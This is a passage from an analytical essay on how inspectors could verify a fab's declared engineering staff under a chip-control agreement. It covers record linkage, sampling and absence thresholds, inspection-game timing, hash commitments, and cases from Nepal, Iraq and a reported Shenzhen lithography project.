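| Did not come to the interview | 8,640 | 27% |
| Under 18 on the cut-off date | 2,973 | 9% |
| Joined too late | 1,035 | 3% |
| Total registered | 32,250 | 100% |

A simple headcount would have put the number of Maoist soldiers at over 30,000. The interviews removed two-fifths of the names, and more than two-thirds of those removed were people who didn't appear. The total also includes 932 people who came forward only at the second stage, 679 of whom the mission accepted.

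The mission automatically disqualified anyone who missed the interview, which was enough for deciding who qualified. A fab inspectorate would also need to find out why people were absent. Some of the 8,640 might have been villagers who had come to the camps to be counted, and others might have been under age or gone home. Some could have been real fighters serving elsewhere. A fighter serving elsewhere corresponds to a diverted engineer, and if the inspectorate struck the engineer's name off the list, it would stop looking for him. This was a concern in Nepal too. In the spring of 2007 the mission responded to reports that the Maoists were keeping arms and fighters outside the camps (UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms, fighters outside*).

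The Maoists had a reason to make their army look large, because verified fighters could later join the state's security forces. In a recording made public in 2009, the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, apparently told his fighters that the movement had inflated its numbers. The interviews gave only limited protection against such inflation. According to a briefing on ReliefWeb, Martin told journalists in 2007 that they were meant to establish age and date of recruitment, not suitability for the security forces. A recruit with a card from the Maoist army and a well-rehearsed joining date might have passed. A host state would have a similar motive to keep its declared staff list full, so a badge issued by the plant should carry no more weight than a card issued by the Maoist army.

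Timing was also a weakness. The Himalayan Times' *Verification deferred on Maoist request* (2007) reports that the second stage was due to start on 14 June 2007, but the mission postponed it at the Maoists' request after the killing of three party members. The reason was serious, and the mission depended on the Maoists' cooperation, so it could hardly have refused. A fab's operator can also give serious reasons for delay, such as a gas leak or a contaminated cleanroom. An agreement should therefore let inspectors watch the gates while they wait.

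The result also went out of date. When officials sorted the verified fighters into groups in 2011, some of those in charge told the Nepalese newspaper Republica that they expected to find fewer people than the UN had recorded. Two rival parties had long claimed that not all of the verified fighters lived in the camps. People can leave the same evening they are counted, whereas a tank will probably still be in its shed a month later, so a fab inspectorate would have to keep returning.

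### Staff numbers under the Biological Weapons Convention

The closest existing practice to declaring technical staff is under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectorate. Its members have exchanged yearly returns since 1987 to build confidence, and since the early 1990s these have covered facilities for defensive biological research. States report the number of people at each facility, divided into military and civilian staff and into scientists, engineers, technicians and administrators, and also report contractors.

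Nobody checks these numbers on site. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. The early declarations give little reason to trust unverified figures, since the Soviet Union took part in the exchange while thousands of its scientists and technicians worked on a secret weapons programme, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992.

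The categories on the form would suit a fab quite well, but the form requires only totals, not the names of all the staff. An inspector at a laboratory that had declared 40 scientists could count 40 people with suitable degrees and still not know whether the same people had worked there the week before.

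## Reconciling the records: matching, sampling and error rates

After a count, inspectors have the declared staff list, payroll registers, insurance files, a badge log and their own notes of whom they saw. To compare these, they must work out which entries refer to the same person, then judge whether more people are missing than ordinary absence and chance would explain. Both judgements are sometimes wrong, and the inspectorate needs to know how often before it accuses anyone.

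### Matching people across records

Identity numbers can't match every record, because clerks mistype digits, foreign engineers get new passport numbers when they renew, and a vendor's service report may contain only a name. Names can also vary between records. For example, the same Chinese surname can appear as Hsu in one and Xu in another because they use different romanization systems.

Statisticians call the solution record linkage, and the most widely used method is one that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. For each field, such as date of birth, it needs two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because of errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. Inspectors can estimate both from pairs they have checked by hand, as in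 *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020), by counting how often the field agrees among true matches and among non-matches. Each field then adds to or subtracts from a score:

score if the field agrees = log₂(m / u)

score if the field differs = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores might be as follows.

| Field | m | u | Score if it agrees | Score if it differs |
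|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.3 |
| Given name | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −5.1 |
| Month of joining the plant | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |

Suppose the staff list has a Hsu Li-wen and the insurance registry has a Xu Liwen, with the same date of birth and starting month. The surname mismatch subtracts 4.3 points and the other fields add 27.2, so the total is 22.9. Each point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person. Those odds start at about one in 3,000, because two lists of 3,000 names make 9 million possible pairs and only 3,000 of them are correct. A score of 22.9 raises the odds to more than 2,500 to 1 in favour.

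Two records with the same full name but different birthdays and starting months would score only 4.7, which puts the odds at more than 100 to 1 against a match. If only the birthdays differ, perhaps because a clerk swapped the day and the month, the score is 14.5 and the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour, so someone should check that pair. Fellegi and Sunter therefore use two cut-offs, with the computer linking pairs above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one, and leaving the rest to a clerk. They proved that for any chosen error rates this rule sends the fewest pairs to the clerk, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains. Adding up the scores assumes that an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely. This isn't quite true, because a careless clerk may get several fields wrong.

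Even without any diversion, a small error rate in matching creates a lot of work for inspectors. If the matching misses 1 percent of true matches on a list of 3,000, 30 people will wrongly appear to be missing from the registry. Each of them also leaves an unmatched entry in the registry, so inspectors have 60 entries to resolve. If they compare the list with three other records and each comparison has an independent 1 percent error rate, about 89 people will fail at least one comparison.

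One percent may be optimistic. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* used children's intensive-care records whose correct matches were known to test the method that links English hospital records. The method wrongly joined different patients in only 0.2 percent of cases but missed 4.1 percent of true matches. Missing 4.1 percent would give the example plant 123 false discrepancies. The errors were more common among ethnic minority patients and where data were missing. A fab would probably have a similar problem with foreign staff, because clerks have transliterated their names in several ways. Many of those staff would be the vendors' engineers, who interest inspectors most. *Reflections on modern methods*, a guide to linkage errors, warns that they generally distort results most when they are associated with whatever the analyst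 is studying.

Lowering the cut-off to find missing matches can add many more false matches than true ones. *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases* describes an attempt to match Brazilian records of stillbirths with reports of dengue in pregnancy, where 191 true matches existed. With a strict cut-off, one program made 125 links, of which 102 were correct. With a looser cut-off, it made 788 links, adding 12 true matches and 651 false ones.

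An inspectorate should prefer the strict cut-off, because a false match could give a ghost employee the insurance record of a real person with the same name, and nobody would look any further. A missed match only takes a clerk some time to resolve. A fab's staff list has a few thousand names, far fewer than the Brazilian databases, so a handful of clerks could check all the doubtful ones in about a week.

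### How many people to check

Inspectors who want to meet people face to face may not have time for all 3,000, so they draw a random sample. If a list has N names, D of them belong to diverted employees and inspectors draw n, the probability that the sample includes at least one diverted employee is:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ

C(N, n) is the number of different samples of n people inspectors could draw from N, and C(N − D, n) is the number of those samples that include no diverted employees. The approximation on the right is good when the sample is a small part of the list. If 150 of the 3,000 employees have been diverted, each draw has a 95 percent chance of picking someone who hasn't been. The chance of this happening 60 times in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted employee.

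The IAEA plans its checks of nuclear material in much the same way. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency judges its sampling by the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of material, roughly what a bomb would need. A fab inspectorate would need a comparable figure for people, such as the 150 experienced staff in the earlier example. Nobody has established the right number, and the required sample size depends heavily on it.

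If only 15 people have gone, a sample of 60 has just a 26 percent chance of including one of them, and inspectors would need to draw about 540 names to reach 95 percent. They can use the job field to reduce that number. If all 15 come from a group of 300 process engineers, sampling 54 of those engineers gives a 95 percent chance of including one.

The sample has to be random, and inspectors should draw it only after the plant has handed over its list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that otherwise a state could cheat with items it knows nobody will inspect. Inspectors should also word a clean result carefully. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, points out that sampling shipments for pests can never prove a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than a certain level, with a known degree of confidence. Similarly, finding all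 sixty sampled engineers at their desks would be good evidence against a diversion of 5 percent of the engineers, but weak evidence against a diversion of half a percent.

### Allowing for honest absence

Inspectors can sample a diverted employee without detecting the diversion. A nuclear inspector who opens an empty container has found something wrong, but an engineer who isn't at his desk may be ill. Inspectors therefore need to know the plant's baseline absence, the share of honestly listed staff that a check will miss because of leave, illness, travel or training.

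This share depends on how long inspectors keep looking. About a tenth of the example plant's staff are away on any one day, but most of them will be back within a couple of weeks. Suppose 3 percent remain unseen after that time. In a sample of 200 people at an honest plant, inspectors would then expect 6 people still unseen. The number would vary by chance, so they need a rule for when it is too high. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such rules for factories that buy parts. The factories test a random sample from each shipment and accept or reject the whole shipment based on the number of bad parts.

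Suppose the rule is to raise an alarm at 11 absences or more. If people are absent independently of each other, the probability of exactly k absences is:

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up from 0 to 10 gives 0.960, so an honest plant would set off a false alarm 4 percent of the time. If the state has diverted 5 percent of the staff, inspectors will miss those people and also 3 percent of the other 95 percent:

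0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785

They should now expect about 16 absences. Repeating the sum with 0.0785 in place of 0.03 gives a probability of 0.080 for 10 or fewer absences, so the alarm detects the diversion 92 percent of the time.

The two-week window raises the detection rate considerably. With a single day's baseline of 10 percent, inspectors would have to set the alarm at 28 to keep false alarms near 4 percent, and they would detect the same diversion only about 61 percent of the time. But a longer window also gives the state more time to bring people back. If half of the 150 returned in time to meet inspectors, the detection rate would drop from 92 percent to around 50 percent. Inspectors should record when they first saw each person, because a group of lithography engineers who all appear on day nine would need explaining.

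The weakest assumption here is that absences are independent, since flu spreads through a crew and a department may send ten people on the same course. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* recommends the beta-binomial formula for pests that occur in clusters, and absences should be handled the same way. If clustering tripled the variance of the count, an honest plant would reach 11 absences about 14 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. An inspectorate that ignored clustering would then make more than three times as many false accusations as it expected.

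A diversion of 15 people would be hard to detect, because it would only raise the expected number of absences in the sample from 6 to 7 and the chance of an alarm from 4 to 9 percent.

To find so few people, inspectors would have to look for everyone on the list more than once and compare the names of those missing each time. In one window at the example plant, they would fail to find about 90 honest employees. If absences in two windows some months apart were independent, only about 3 of those 90 would be missing both times, whereas all 15 diverted employees would be unless the state recalled them. In practice, some honest staff are on parental leave or seriously ill for months. There might be 30 of them, few enough for inspectors to visit each one.

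### Combining results from several plants

A state that wanted 1,000 people could take 50 from each of 20 plants with 3,000 staff each, or 1.7 percent of each plant's list. With the same sample of 200 and an alarm at 11 mismatches, each plant would have only about a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm, and its managers could blame an unusually bad month for record-keeping.

Taken together, the plants look very different. Inspectors have sampled 4,000 people, and 3 percent baseline absence would account for 120 of the absences. With the diversion, they should find about 185:

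4,000 × (0.0167 + 0.9833 × 0.03) ≈ 185

The standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone usually moves the total, is the square root of 4,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 11. The excess of 65 is six times that. If inspectors set a pooled alarm at 140, it would go off falsely about 4 percent of the time and would almost certainly detect the 1,000.

Pooling also prevents the opposite mistake of treating a single false alarm as evidence of cheating. If an inspectorate tests 20 honest plants separately, each with a 4 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 percent. Inspectors should therefore expect about one alarm among 20 plants even if nothing is wrong.

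The pooled result is less certain than six standard deviations suggests, because it assumes that honest absence is 3 percent. The 65 extra absences are 1.6 percent of the 4,000 people sampled, so if honest absence were 4.6 percent, the plants would have about 185 absences without diverting anybody. Sampling four times as many people would halve the effect of chance relative to the sample, but it would not reduce an error of 1.6 percentage points in the baseline. A school holiday or a wave of flu could easily cause an error that large. The host state would also have a reason to argue for a high baseline during the negotiations, because each extra percentage point would let it remove 30 more people from a plant of 3,000 without being questioned.

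Tracing the absentees works better than just counting them. Inspectors try to establish where each of the 185 is, preferably by meeting him or through an independent record, such as a foreign supplier's confirmation that he is on its training course. In a hypothetical case, they can account for 95 percent of the honest absentees, and the state produces convincing stories for half of the diverted ones.

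| | Absences found | Still unexplained after tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% baseline, no diversion | 120 | 6 |
| 4.6% baseline, no diversion | 185 | 9 |
| 3% baseline, 1,000 diverted | 185 | 39 |

Before tracing, the second and third cases look identical. Afterwards, the second has 9 unexplained absences and the third has 39, and the mistake about the baseline amounts to 3 people instead of 65. The conclusion now depends on how well tracing works. If inspectors could account for only 80 percent of honest absentees, the second case would have 37 unexplained absences, and they would again be unable to distinguish it from the third. They can measure that percentage at plants in countries that have no reason to cheat, although those plants may keep better records or have more helpful staff.

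A small team can trace 185 people in a few weeks. Tracing also produces names, so the inspectorate can ask a government about 39 particular engineers, which puts it in a stronger position than reporting a statistical excess would.

### Estimating how many people neither list includes

Samples from the staff list can't find an undeclared worker, because his name isn't there to draw. Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake have a method that might seem to help. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch some more and see what share of the second catch has marks. The same arithmetic works with two lists of people. If there are n₁ names on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

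N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a plant's payrolls list 2,800 people and an outside canteen's accounts list 2,700, with 2,650 on both. The payrolls then include 98.1 percent of the people in the canteen's accounts. If they include the same share of everyone at the plant, the total is 2,800 × 2,700 / 2,650, or about 2,853. The two lists together name 2,850 people, which leaves an estimated 3 people on neither.

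The estimate can be extended from the canteen's customers to everyone at the plant only if the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. The lists can't show whether this is true, because that depends on how many people are on neither. *drpop* (2021), a paper on software for such estimates, makes the general point that the total can't be worked out without an assumption limiting how the lists depend on each other.

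If one party compiles both lists, the assumption fails and the estimate can miss hidden workers entirely. Suppose the plant's managers keep another 150 workers off both lists. The three numbers in the formula don't change, so the estimate is still 2,853, although the true total is now about 3,000. The large overlap between the lists even makes the records look unusually complete. A host state that controls the payroll and the registry can produce this result at will. The method is useful only when at least one list comes from someone who had no part in hiding people, such as a foreign equipment maker that keeps its own record of the technicians it has trained.

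Lists compiled honestly can also mislead. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of two lists that mostly cover different regions. At a fab, the divide might be between 1,000 shift workers and 1,000 day staff. Suppose one list has 90 percent of the shift workers and 30 percent of the day staff, and the other has the reverse. Each has 1,200 names, 540 people are on both, and the formula gives 2,667 when there are only 2,000. If inspectors apply it to the two groups separately, they get the correct 1,000 for each. This works when they know what divides the lists and have recorded it for everyone. With a third list, they can use models that represent dependence between pairs of lists, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the usual ones still assume no interaction among all the lists at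 once.

Missed matches also distort this estimate, because they make the overlap between the lists look smaller. If inspectors miss 1 percent of the 2,650 true matches, the estimate rises from 2,853 to about 2,882, and they may look for 29 workers who don't exist. That error is much larger than the estimated 3 people missing from both lists, so correcting it matters more than the estimate itself. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) proposes a simple correction whose margin of error is easy to calculate. The method can also help inspectors decide how many records to match again as a check.

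Two-list estimation is therefore a reasonable way to look for undeclared workers inside a declared plant, where some outsider may have met them. It is nearly useless for detecting the staff of a secret fab, because such a fab would not share services such as a canteen with a declared plant.

### When to visit and when to raise an alarm

The formulas for sampling and alarms come largely from quality control, where nobody is trying to outwit the inspector. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) uses this difference to distinguish quality control from inspections of a party that may cheat. A host state that knows the inspection schedule can choose when to cheat and by how much. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) accordingly treats inspection as a statistical test within a game, where the inspector and the inspected party each choose a strategy with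 the other in mind.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers how an inspector should time a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods when the inspected party can keep track of the visits as they happen. If being caught ends the cheating but carries no further penalty, the inspector's best strategy is to make every possible set of dates equally likely. With three headcounts to use in twelve months, the chance of a headcount in the first month is 3 in 12. If there is one, the chance for the second month falls to 2 in 11, and if not, it rises to 3 in 11. A heavier penalty lets the inspector deter cheating with a lower chance of a visit each month and save more visits for later in the year.

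In a version of the game where the number of visits is fixed and the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the state behaves legally while any visits remain and cheats once they have run out. At the example plant, the engineers might leave the day after the third count. The treaty could instead set an average frequency and use a public random draw, which von Stengel mentions as a possible extension. If each month had its own 1-in-4 chance of a count, the plant could never be sure that it had seen the last one.

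The drawback of the monthly draw is that some stretches would go unchecked by chance. A six-month diversion would have an 18 percent chance of meeting no count, compared with 9 percent if three dates were scattered at random over the year and the state had chosen its six months in advance. The monthly draw still seems the better choice for a fab, because with three visits a year a state can wait to see how many are left before it moves anybody.

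Random timing isn't always best in theory. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses a facility with a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one lighter visit in between, where the aim is to detect cheating quickly. If the state can see the visit and start cheating straight after it, the inspector should pick a fixed date, which is halfway through the year if inspections make no errors. If the state has to decide beforehand when to start cheating, the date should be random. The fixed date works because the model assumes that a visit can detect cheating that began earlier. That holds for missing nuclear material, but a state that knew the date of a headcount could move its engineers off site beforehand. A fab inspectorate therefore has a strong reason to choose its dates at random.

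The alarm threshold can come out of the same kind of reasoning. An inspectorate that raises the alarm at 9 absences instead of 11 will catch more diversions and accuse more honest plants. Avenhaus's model weighs the two by asking what the state stands to gain or lose. Suppose it gains d if it cheats undetected, loses b if inspectors detect the cheating, and loses f if it is honest but suffers a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real diversion, the state does better by staying honest if:

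−f × α > −b × (1 − β) + d × β

The left side is its average result if it is honest, and the right side is its average result if it cheats. The results below are for different thresholds, with the sample of 200, a diversion of 150 people, and invented values of f = 1, b = 10 and d = 60.

| Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | State's result if honest | State's result if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
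| 9 absences | 15% | 98% | −0.15 | −8.5 |
| 11 absences | 4% | 92% | −0.04 | −4.4 |
| 12 absences | 1.8% | 87% | −0.02 | −0.7 |
| 13 absences | 0.8% | 80% | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The state gains from cheating if the alarm threshold is 13, but not if it is 12. Since false alarms harm both sides, the inspectorate should choose the highest threshold that still deters cheating, which here is 12. If a secret fab were worth 100 to the state instead of 60, a threshold of 12 would no longer deter it, and the inspectorate would have to lower the threshold to 11. Nobody can measure these values, and the state would not reveal its own, but the inequality still shows which way to move the threshold. The more a secret fab is worth, or the weaker the punishment, the more false alarms the inspectorate has to accept. It can accept more of them if an alarm leads only to tracing the absentees and not to a public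 accusation.

Avenhaus also finds that the inspector should announce the false-alarm rate in advance and commit to carrying out the checks. If the commitment is credible, the state's best reply is to comply. Without it, an inspectorate that trusted the state would be tempted to skip checks that could only produce false alarms, and the state would know it. This suggests writing the sample size and the threshold into a fab treaty, so that a future director with a tight budget can't quietly drop them.

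If the threshold is announced, a state can work out how many people it could divert with little risk of detection. The table assumes a diversion of 150 people. If the state diverts only 15, an alarm set at 11 detects it 9 percent of the time. Even if 15 people are worth only a tenth as much to the state as 150, its average result from cheating is about +4.5, so the single-plant test doesn't deter small diversions.

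Repeating the test helps, but detecting a small loss of staff can still take years. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when checks continue indefinitely and both sides discount the future, an inspector can judge a test by its average run lengths, meaning the average number of checks until an alarm when the state is honest and when it is cheating. With a fresh sample of 200 every quarter and an alarm at 11, an honest plant would set off a false alarm about once in 25 checks, or every six years. A plant that had lost 150 people would usually set off the alarm at the first check, while one that had lost 15 would take about 11 checks on average, or nearly three years.

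## What a state that controls the records could still hide

The calculations so far allow for honest mistakes and ordinary absence, but not for a host state that controls the records. The tax office and the social-insurance agency answer to the government, domestic banks can rarely refuse it, and the plant runs its own payroll and badge system. A government that arranged a diversion could make every record agree with the declared staff list, so inspectors who found no discrepancies might still not know whether the list was accurate.

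Almost all the value of checking a staff list against several records comes from the records' independence, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a list is false, and then find that three records all agree with it. All three would agree with an honest list 95 percent of the time, once clerks had resolved the usual errors. If three separate keepers held the records and a false list had a 20 percent chance of getting past each of them, all three would agree with it only 0.8 percent of the time, so finding agreement would lower the inspectors' suspicion from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if one authority controlled all three records and could make them agree with a false list 90 percent of the time, the same finding would lower it only to about 9.5 percent.

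A cheating state would want its records to agree, so a disagreement between them is still informative. An audit of state-run records is therefore better at catching mistakes and clumsy schemes than at showing that a state is honest.

How far the objection applies depends on who is cheating. A plant manager acting alone can edit the payroll and the badge log but not the tax office's files. A security service that controls the plant might prefer not to tell the tax office its plans, so the plant's records and the tax office's could disagree. Only a government that brought all the relevant agencies into the scheme could make all the records match, and even it could not make them match an on-site headcount.

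### Which checks would reveal what

| What the state is hiding | Checks most likely to reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed staff who work full time elsewhere | Repeated headcounts with identity checks | Payroll, registry, a badge log the plant controls |
| Stand-ins who use the names of absent engineers | Older photographs or fingerprints, interviews about recent work | Payroll, registry, a count without identity checks |
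| Listed staff who work elsewhere part of the week | Each person's attendance over many counts | Payroll, registry, a single count, interviews |
| A list that was padded from the start | Records from before the agreement, comparison with similar plants | Comparison of the list with new state-run records |
| People who were never declared | Records held abroad, intelligence, whistleblowers | Every check that starts from the list |

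Inspectors would need repeated headcounts to detect engineers who are diverted part-time. Suppose an honest engineer misses 10 percent of weekday counts, while one who also spends two days a week at a secret site misses 46 percent. Inspectors could learn almost nothing about either engineer from one count. After six counts, or two years' worth at three a year, the diverted engineer has a 58 percent chance of having missed at least three, compared with 1.6 percent for the honest one. Among 1,200 honest day staff, about 19 would also have missed at least three, few enough to interview. The method works much less well if the state can call people back during a count.

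If a list was false from the beginning, inspectors may mistake the false entries for normal absence. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 people on the example plant's first list never work there. In a two-week check, inspectors would fail to find those 100 and about 87 real staff, or 6.2 percent of the list. If they took this as the plant's baseline absence, they would accept the same gap in every later check. Measuring baseline absence at other plants would help, as would comparing the missing names across checks, since the same 100 people would be missing each time.

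Padding is harder to find if the extra people are real and come to work. A plant might list a junior technician as a senior etch engineer from the first day, while the real senior engineer never appears on any list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a state has named the right people by looking at publications and social media, testing whether people have the knowledge their role requires, and asking whether the number of staff in that role is normal for the industry.

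### The Shenzhen lithography project

The closest recent example of chip specialists working in secret is at a laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers there completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. Only ASML sells these machines commercially. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

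One veteran engineer who joined the project from ASML received a large signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names. The team included recently retired engineers. About 100 recent graduates took lithography components apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk.

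Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the wider effort, sent employees to offices, fabs and research centres across China. Members of its semiconductor teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week. Those with more sensitive tasks also had limited access to phones, and the company kept teams apart so that they would not know about each other's work.

Nearly all of these details come from anonymous sources. One person described the engineer's card, and another independently confirmed that recruits received false identities to hide who they were from other workers. Reuters based its account of the arrangements at Huawei on people familiar with the company's operations. Reuters had documents for other parts of the story, including government policies that offered returning specialists bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, patent filings, and auction listings for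 old ASML equipment. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to its questions. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) summarises the investigation but adds no confirmation.

China was also under no agreement to declare the laboratory or its staff or to admit inspectors, so nobody checked the false names against a payroll or a headcount. The laboratory's purpose is to develop a machine that fabs would use, so it is not itself a fab.

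Reuters doesn't specify whether the false cards were site passes or national identity documents. A false site pass would hide an engineer's name from his co-workers but leave his tax and insurance records unchanged. With a national identity card, the state could give him a second legal identity, including a bank account and a pension record, and a test for invalid identity numbers would find nothing wrong. Inspectors could compare photographs or fingerprints across all the declared plants to look for one person under two names, but this would work only if both names were on declared lists.

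Huawei's rule that engineers stay at a secret compound from Monday to Friday would make some diversions easier to detect. An engineer there can't also be at a declared plant during the week, so weekday headcounts at the plant would repeatedly show him as absent. The rule would not help inspectors find a recruit who had never been on a declared list.

The case is better evidence that a state can conceal specialists than that those specialists can soon produce chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described an EUV prototype that had still not produced any chips. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported that experts doubted China could develop a viable machine within the next decade, though the prototype it discussed was another company's light source.

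### The work of keeping false records consistent

The work of keeping many false records consistent for years is less of an obstacle for a state than one reply to the independence objection suggests. The state would have to falsify the badge log for diverted staff, but not their payroll or insurance records. A shift technician who works 182 shifts a year and passes a card reader eight times per shift creates about 1,456 entries a year. For 150 people over three years, that comes to about 655,000 entries, which a computer could generate in seconds.

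Unplanned events are harder to account for in an invented log. The log might show an engineer in the cleanroom on a night when a gas leak had emptied the building, or at his desk on a day when a foreign vendor's technician waited for him and he never came. Somebody has to notice and correct each contradiction before inspectors find it, and that person has to know about the scheme.

A state that tells few people about a secret will find it harder to keep its records consistent, because people who don't know the secret can expose it by mistake. Kay, who led several of the nuclear inspections in Iraq, gives an example in the Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). In 1991 Iraqi security forces moved equipment for enriching uranium onto a military base, apparently without telling the commander what it was. He refused to let the inspectors in but allowed them to climb a water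 tower inside the fence. Within two minutes they saw dust from a convoy carrying the equipment out the back of the base. A payroll clerk who had never heard of the secret fab could make a similar mistake by stopping the shift premium of a technician who no longer worked shifts.

Private papers can also contradict official files. In January 2003 inspectors in Iraq found about 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Iraqi officials said that researchers sometimes took work home. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, suspected that the authorities had put papers in private houses to hide them.

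The consistency argument is therefore strongest for a large diversion that affects shift work and contact with outsiders, and weak if a state diverts a few salaried engineers who work alone at a desk.

### Copies and commitments from before an agreement

A state can't tailor its records to a staff list it has not yet written, so records made before the list would be useful if inspectors could be sure that nobody had altered them since. A plant could hand over copies before negotiations began, or it could publish only a hash, a short string computed from the records that would come out different if anyone edited them.

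In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya recommends the second approach for chips. TSMC would build a Merkle tree from its records of chip identity numbers by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It would publish that final hash and keep the records private.

A plant could do the same with its staff records. If the list had 3,000 names, the plant could later prove that a particular engineer was on it by revealing that engineer's entry and 12 hashes, without identifying anyone else. The plant would need to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing. Otherwise, someone could guess names and birthdays, hash the guesses and learn who was on the list.

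nacicankaya argues that such a commitment is most credible when it predates any dispute, because people will question all records of past production once the political stakes are high. Iraq questioned documents in this way in 1991. In Iraq's *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991), its foreign minister suggested that inspectors had entered buildings before staff arrived in order to plant papers. He said that Iraq would recognise only the documents on two lists drawn up during the inspection. An earlier hash could settle a dispute of this kind over a declared plant's payroll, since the plant itself would have supplied it. It could not authenticate the files of a secret fab, because nobody would have hashed those files.

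A hash also doesn't show that the original record was true. For chips, nacicankaya considers this objection contrived, because somebody would have had to make unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them. That answer is less convincing for staff records, because a government that expected an agreement could move people and revise old files while it negotiated. If a plant hashed its 2022 payroll in 2027, the hash would prove only that the payroll had not changed since 2027.

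People are also harder to match to old records than chips are. An inspector can read the number burnt into a chip through pins on the circuit board, and that number is very hard to alter, whereas an engineer can arrive with a new identity card. A photograph or fingerprint would make an older staff record much more useful, but the employer may never have collected fingerprints, and an old photograph may not look much like the person.

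Commitments would be most useful against a state that decided to cheat only after its plants had made them.

### Records held abroad

Records outside the host state's control answer the independence objection more directly. Weapons inspectors in Iraq used them to show that an official staff list was incomplete. In December 2002, at Blix's request, Iraq named the people who had worked on its weapons programmes. The list contained more than 500 names, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2002). About 400 of these people had worked on the biological, chemical and missile programmes, which were Blix's responsibility.

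Blix told the Security Council that an earlier United Nations commission had interviewed or otherwise identified more than 3,500 people from Iraq's weapons programmes, far more than Iraq itself had named (United Nations, *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts*, 2003). After he raised the shortfall in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names, but its list was still less than a seventh as long as the commission's.

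The gap was good evidence that the list was incomplete, but not that Iraq was hiding an active weapons programme. After the American-led invasion that March, search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraqi officials may have named only the more important people, or may have been unwilling to help. A fab inspectorate that found a similar gap should ask where the missing people were before inferring that a secret plant exists.

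Inspectors running such a check would start with an outside list of people who know chipmaking and ask the host state to account for each one. The United Nations compiled its list over years of interviews and document searches. A new fab inspectorate would have to rely on companies and foreign governments, whose records would have large gaps.

A former employer such as ASML knows who worked on which part of a machine and when they left, but it may know nothing about their next job. Reuters reports that European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former staff, and ASML says it cannot control where they work. An equipment vendor may have more recent information if it trains a plant's engineers and services its machines. If it trained forty engineers for a declared plant, its technicians might notice when five of them were no longer there. But the vendor has no such contact with a plant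 that buys used equipment. According to Reuters' sources, the Shenzhen project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and sometimes used intermediaries to hide the buyer.

Banks and border agencies could add less evidence. A foreign bank might see wages that crossed a border, but not a bonus paid in yuan into a Chinese account. Border records could show that a lithography specialist had moved to China and had not left, but not where he worked. People with two passports can also be hard to follow through travel records, and two of Reuters' sources said that some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and permission to keep both nationalities.

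Patents and papers are easier to obtain. Reuters found that the team of Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months at a Shanghai research institute. Inspectors could use patents and papers to locate returning specialists and to notice when someone who used to publish regularly had stopped. Many people stop publishing because they become managers or join a private company, so a gap would only be a reason to ask about them.

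### How well large workforces have kept secrets

Diverted engineers could give a scheme away, and so might the colleagues they left behind, even if those colleagues don't know it exists.

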